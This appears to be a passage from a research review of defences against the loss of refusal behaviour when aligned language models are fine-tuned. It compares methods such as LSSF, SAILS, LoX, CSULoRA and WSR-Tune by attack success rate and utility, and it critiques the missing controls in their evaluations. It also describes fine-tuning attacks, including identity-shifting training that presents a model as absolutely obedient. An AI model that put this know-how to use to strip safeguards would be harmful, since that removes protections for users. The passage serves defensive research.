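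LSSF restored refusal almost completely in two models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After LoRA training on news classification with harmful data mixed in, Llama refused 4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench. LSSF raised this to 100%, while classification accuracy fell from 86% to 85%. After full fine-tuning on medical questions, LSSF raised refusals from 11% to 99%, while BLEU, which measures similarity to reference answers, fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

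An earlier method called RESTA adds the complete safety vector instead of its low-rank part. On the medical task, it raised Llama's refusals to 91% but lowered BLEU to 0.18. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to parts of the safety vector that suppress general abilities. However, the complete vector may also have done more damage because it was a larger change, so a scaled-down version would have been a fairer comparison.

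One experiment gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training. Full fine-tuning on a jailbreak dataset raised its refusals of harmful requests in AdvBench from 87% to 98%, but lowered its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, from 81.7% to 35.0%. Adding only the low-rank part of this update to the original model also gave 98% refusals, and the IFEval score was 81.9%. Scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge were also slightly higher than the original model's.

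In that experiment, a projection kept the improvement in refusals and removed nearly all of the measured damage. DARE, which removes random entries of an update and enlarges the rest to preserve its average strength, gave the same refusal rate but an IFEval score of only 45.9%. DARE is the closest thing to a random control in this study, but because it preserves that strength, it doesn't show whether a smaller random part, or simply a smaller update, would also have worked. The tests of ability also don't measure whether the model began to refuse harmless requests.

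### Choosing directions for the safety training itself

*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* reports that LoRA consistently does worse than full fine-tuning on safety benchmarks, even though a low-rank safety subspace should also make refusal easier to teach with LoRA. The paper's proposed explanation is that activations mix many concepts along the same directions, so LoRA has trouble finding the ones relevant to safety.

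The paper's method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder to find the features that differ most between safe and unsafe responses. Each feature corresponds to a direction in the model's activations. SAILS combines these directions into perpendicular ones and uses them as the starting columns of B, the LoRA matrix that determines which outputs an update can affect. Training can then change both B and the other LoRA matrix, A. An optional loss term encourages the activations to stay within the chosen subspace.

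Gemma-2-9B trained with SAILS gave safe responses to as many as 99.6% of requests, 7.4 percentage points more than with full fine-tuning, even though SAILS trained only 0.19% of the weights. A small update can therefore teach refusal very effectively, but the reason could be the different starting point. SAILS starts B with nonzero perpendicular columns, while ordinary LoRA starts it at zero. Starting from random perpendicular columns of the same length would test whether the safety features themselves are responsible.

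The paper's proof that directly searching the activations fails doesn't settle this either, because the search it analyses can return only one direction, the difference between the average safe and unsafe activations. A direct search that returned several directions could do better. The title of *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* shows that LoRA's supposed disadvantage is also disputed.

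### Comparing the trials

The table gives one result for each of the main defences against later fine-tuning. The trials used different requests and graders, so only the change within each row is meaningful. The Safe LoRA and SaLoRA results come from Marchenko Breneur and colleagues.

| Defence | Model | Fine-tuning data | Safety, without → with defence | Utility, without → with defence | Equally strong random or uniform constraint |
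|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoX | LLaMA-2-7B with added safety training | Dolly | ASR 52% → 7% | Helpfulness 2.07 → 2.23 out of 5 | No random directions; tested strengthening the whole alignment update |
| Safe LoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Instructions with 5% harmful data | ASR 60.6% → 62.1% | IFEval 83.0% → 80.9% | None in this trial |
| SaLoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Same | ASR 60.6% → 40.6% | IFEval 83.0% → 81.6% | None in this trial |
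| CSULoRA | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Same | ASR 60.6% → 1.7% | IFEval 83.0% → 79.2% | None |
| WSR-Tune | Llama-2-7B-Chat | GSM8K | Average ASR 20.8% → 6.9% | GSM8K 41.2% → 39.0% | No random selection; tested the same rule in ordinary coordinates |
| LSSF | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Medical questions | Refusals 11% → 99% | BLEU 0.44 → 0.42 | Tested the complete safety vector, at a different strength |

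### Whether the chosen directions explain the gains

Most of these defences clearly improve safety, but the evidence that they do so by finding the right directions is much weaker. One reason for doubt is that they treat their chosen directions in opposite ways. Safe LoRA and CSULoRA keep the part of the update that lies along the alignment directions, while null-space defences remove the part that responds to harmful prompts. Both approaches could be right, since the two sets of directions differ. But both also make the update smaller, which could explain at least some of their success.

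Projection tests by Ponkshe and colleagues give a reason to doubt Safe LoRA's choice of projection. Harmful updates kept more of their effect when projected onto the leading alignment directions than onto random ones. On that evidence, projecting onto random directions should be safer. The tests used full fine-tuning, so the result might differ with LoRA.

Weakening an update can produce a low ASR by itself. In the WSR-Tune experiments on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the competing defences AsFT and SafeDelta reduced the average ASR to 5.3% and 5.6%, slightly below WSR-Tune's. But the models' accuracy on GSM8K was just under 20%, about what Ponkshe and colleagues measured for Llama-2 before fine-tuning, so these defences had apparently prevented almost all of the learning. WSR-Tune kept most of the gain in accuracy, which it wouldn't have done if it had drastically reduced the update.

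LoX strengthens the earlier alignment update and doesn't shrink the later fine-tuning update, so it needs a different control. Perin and colleagues compared strengthening only the leading directions of the alignment update with strengthening all of it. On Alpaca, strengthening only the top six directions gave the lowest attack success rate at every value of α, although it changed the weights least. This supports their choice of the leading directions.

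The results for another attack, identity shifting, show no clear advantage for a low-rank change. This attack trains the model on ten examples that present it as an absolutely obedient agent. Three versions of LoX changed the weights by roughly the same amount, just under half the norm of the alignment update. The average ASR was 42% with six directions, 55% with 100 and 51% with the whole update, compared with 84% without LoX. The six-direction average is uncertain because its three runs ranged from 12% to 77%.

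Simpler controls worked about as well as Xie and Alanwar's separate limits on each matrix, and protecting a safety subspace could also turn out to be unnecessary.

The control missing from CSULoRA's evaluation would take almost no extra work. Researchers could multiply the finished LoRA update by 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on, and measure ASR and utility at each strength. CSULoRA would need to be safer than these scaled-down models at equal utility. For defences that act during training, the equivalent control would be ordinary fine-tuning at several learning rates and training lengths.

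A second control would use random subspaces of the same dimension and adjust the projection strength to remove the same share of the update's norm. A third would derive the protected directions from another stereotyped response, such as a fixed greeting. If those directions protected refusal equally well, the subspace would matter for starting or formatting an answer, but not for safety in particular.

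### Longer training and adversarial training

A defence that only delays the loss of refusal is still useful against accidental damage, but it won't stop someone who is willing to train for longer. Perin and colleagues tested LoX against longer training by fine-tuning for six epochs at higher learning rates. On Dolly, the most helpful model without LoX had an attack success rate of 60%, compared with 33% for the most helpful model with LoX, and their helpfulness scores were close (3.03 and 2.89). LoX still helped, but 33% is far above the 7% it had achieved with ordinary training.

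On GSM8K, LoX did not help at the highest learning rate. The ASR was the same with LoX as without it after one and six epochs, and higher with LoX after two. At a lower learning rate, LoX reduced the ASR of the most accurate model from 16% to 5%. Perin and colleagues think LoX works by moving the model away from the edge of the region where it refuses. These results fit that explanation, since a large enough change in training can still take the model out of the region.

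Results with deliberately harmful data were also uneven. LoX reduced the ASR from 63% to 9% after five epochs on 100 harmful examples. Against the identity-shifting attack, it worked well on average for the model with the most safety training, but raised the ASR from 69% to 81% for the model with the least. Mistral-7B resisted the same attack much better with LoX. In one version, its ASR was 3% with LoX and 37% without, although the runs without LoX ranged from 0% to 68%.

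CSULoRA and LSSF also worked when the training data included harmful examples. Both are optional repairs, so they suit a company that fine-tunes models for its customers and controls the final weights. An attacker with a copy of the weights would skip the repair, and could also skip the constraints that null-space defences and WSR-Tune impose during training. Of the defences in the table, only LoX protects weights after a developer has released them.

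The trials of WSR-Tune used harmless downstream data, such as mathematics, medical questions and news, so their results are relevant to accidental damage to safety, but not to an attacker who trains a model to comply with harmful requests. The size of the benefit also depended on the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fine-tuned on GSM8K, that rate averaged 3.6%, so WSR-Tune could lower it by at most 3.6 percentage points.

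### Whether the defences separate safety from utility

Several of these defences made models safer with little or no loss of utility. This is much better than the proportional loss that Ponkshe and colleagues concluded was unavoidable when projecting an update to make a model safer. LSSF restored nearly all refusals with little loss on the new task, and CSULoRA lowered Gemma's ASR without lowering its utility. A LoRA version of WSR-Tune reduced the average ASR of a safety-tuned Llama-3.1-8B model from 47.5% to 10.4%, while its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 57.2% to 59.3%. That version also used PiSSA's starting values for A and B, which may have contributed.

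These results are evidence against the claim that every projection causes a proportional loss in performance. They don't show that safety has its own subspace, because a defence can work without one. LoX is the clearest example. If fine-tuning overrides refusal by raising the model's score for answering, LoX could prevent that by raising the score for refusing beforehand, even if the same weights also affected other behaviour.

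Some of the defences also use input directions, which Ponkshe and colleagues did not test. WSR-Tune takes these from harmful prompts and refusals, and CSULoRA combines input and output directions.

In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, WSR-Tune's protected input directions covered 53% of the squared size of the activations for new safety examples and 36% for mathematics problems when 10% of the entries were frozen. In the ordinary coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. WSR-Tune's coordinates therefore separate safety from mathematics better than the ordinary ones, but the protected directions still cover a large share of the mathematics activations. Some of this separation would probably appear for any type of text used to build the coordinates, since they are chosen to fit that text.

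A partial separation of this kind is compatible with both sets of results. A defence could then protect refusal more than it restricts a new task, even if no direction belongs only to safety. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues take a similar view of their own method, describing its subspace as a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or mixed up with other learning. They do not claim that it guarantees safe behaviour.
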